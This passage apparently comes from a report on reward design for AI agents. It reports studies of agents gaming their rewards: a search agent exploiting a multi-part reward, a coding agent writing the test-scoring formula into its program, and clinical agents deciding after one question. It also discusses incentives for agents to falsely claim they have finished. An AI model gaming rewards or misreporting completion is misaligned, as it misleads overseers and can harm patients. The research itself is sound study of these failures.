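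*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a search agent learned to exploit a five-part reward, Verma made the reward depend on correctness as well. Using the F1 score alone was not a safe alternative, because training on it collapsed in a setting where training on the multi-part reward did not.

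A strict gate can separate good steps from bad ones in successful attempts, but it gives failed attempts no partial credit, so it cannot help an agent that has never succeeded. Setting the final potential to zero also removes partial credit from a failed attempt's total reward.

Designers can also give partial credit early in training and then withdraw it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, an algorithm that shrinks the extra reward until only the original one remains, so that the best policy at the end of training is the one the designer wanted. The agent may still have trouble finding that policy if it has spent most of its training learning to stop at 80%.

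Withdrawing credit for partial progress matters less if finishing the task already earns a much larger reward. That may be why ADMIRE did no worse when Zheng and colleagues kept its milestone weight constant.

Early stopping is harder to prevent because the agent may appear to have done what the user asked. More room for text does not help an agent that has learned to stop before using it, and it did not solve the problem for the web agents in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*. With four times as much room, the best agent answered about three percentage points more of the questions, but its F1 score fell from 0.453 to 0.431.

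### Shortcuts under final-outcome rewards

Rewarding only the final score avoids rewarding unfinished work, but it doesn't constrain how the agent gets its result. Yang and colleagues saw this when they trained agents to write machine-learning programs. One task was to pick out the phrase in a tweet that conveyed its sentiment. When test performance was the only reward, the agent stopped training models and instead wrote the scoring formula into its program, then used it to search the test tweets for the best phrase.

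They attribute this partly to the difficulty of loading the training data. An agent that cannot get credit for loading the data correctly has little reason to keep trying once it finds another way to score. In this case, partial credit for loading the data could make a shortcut less attractive.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) tested final-outcome rewards more directly. They built three simulated medical tasks in which an agent asks for findings such as test results, then chooses an action. Because they had defined the patients and the rules, they could calculate the best sequence of questions for each case. They trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model with GRPO and evaluated every version with the same final score.

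Training on outcomes often raised the average score while making the agent's procedure worse. Some agents learned to ask only one question before deciding, which worked for common cases but failed in rare emergencies. For one simulated patient with severe abdominal pain, the best procedure was to gather four findings before emergency treatment, but the outcome-trained agent made its decision after one.

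The outcome reward in these experiments included a penalty for each question, so the agents had a direct incentive to ask fewer. Even an agent that had first learned from examples to question carefully asked fewer questions after reinforcement learning and did worse on high-risk cases. An outcome reward without that penalty might have had a weaker effect.

Extra credit for questions that reduced uncertainty improved results on the diagnostic task in all three training runs. It also avoided the collapse on high-risk cases that occurred in one of the outcome-only runs, but the test set contained only two such cases, so the results for them are especially uncertain. When adjusting drug doses, the agent asked unnecessary questions if the credit was too high and gathered too little evidence if it was too low.

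Neither experiment tested whether final-outcome rewards teach agents to hide obstacles or to falsely claim that they have finished. The incentive to do so depends on how the outcome is checked. If a program inspects the real result, a false claim and an honest report of failure both earn 0, so the reward favours neither. If a judge relies on the agent's own account, a convincing false claim can earn 1.

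A designer can give honesty a higher score by changing what counts as success. On a benchmark from vivo AI Lab, an agent given an impossible request passes by refusing it or asking for clarification. It fails if it makes a decision about money or private data without consulting the user, even if it appears to complete the task. The lab's published training formula has no term equivalent to these rules.
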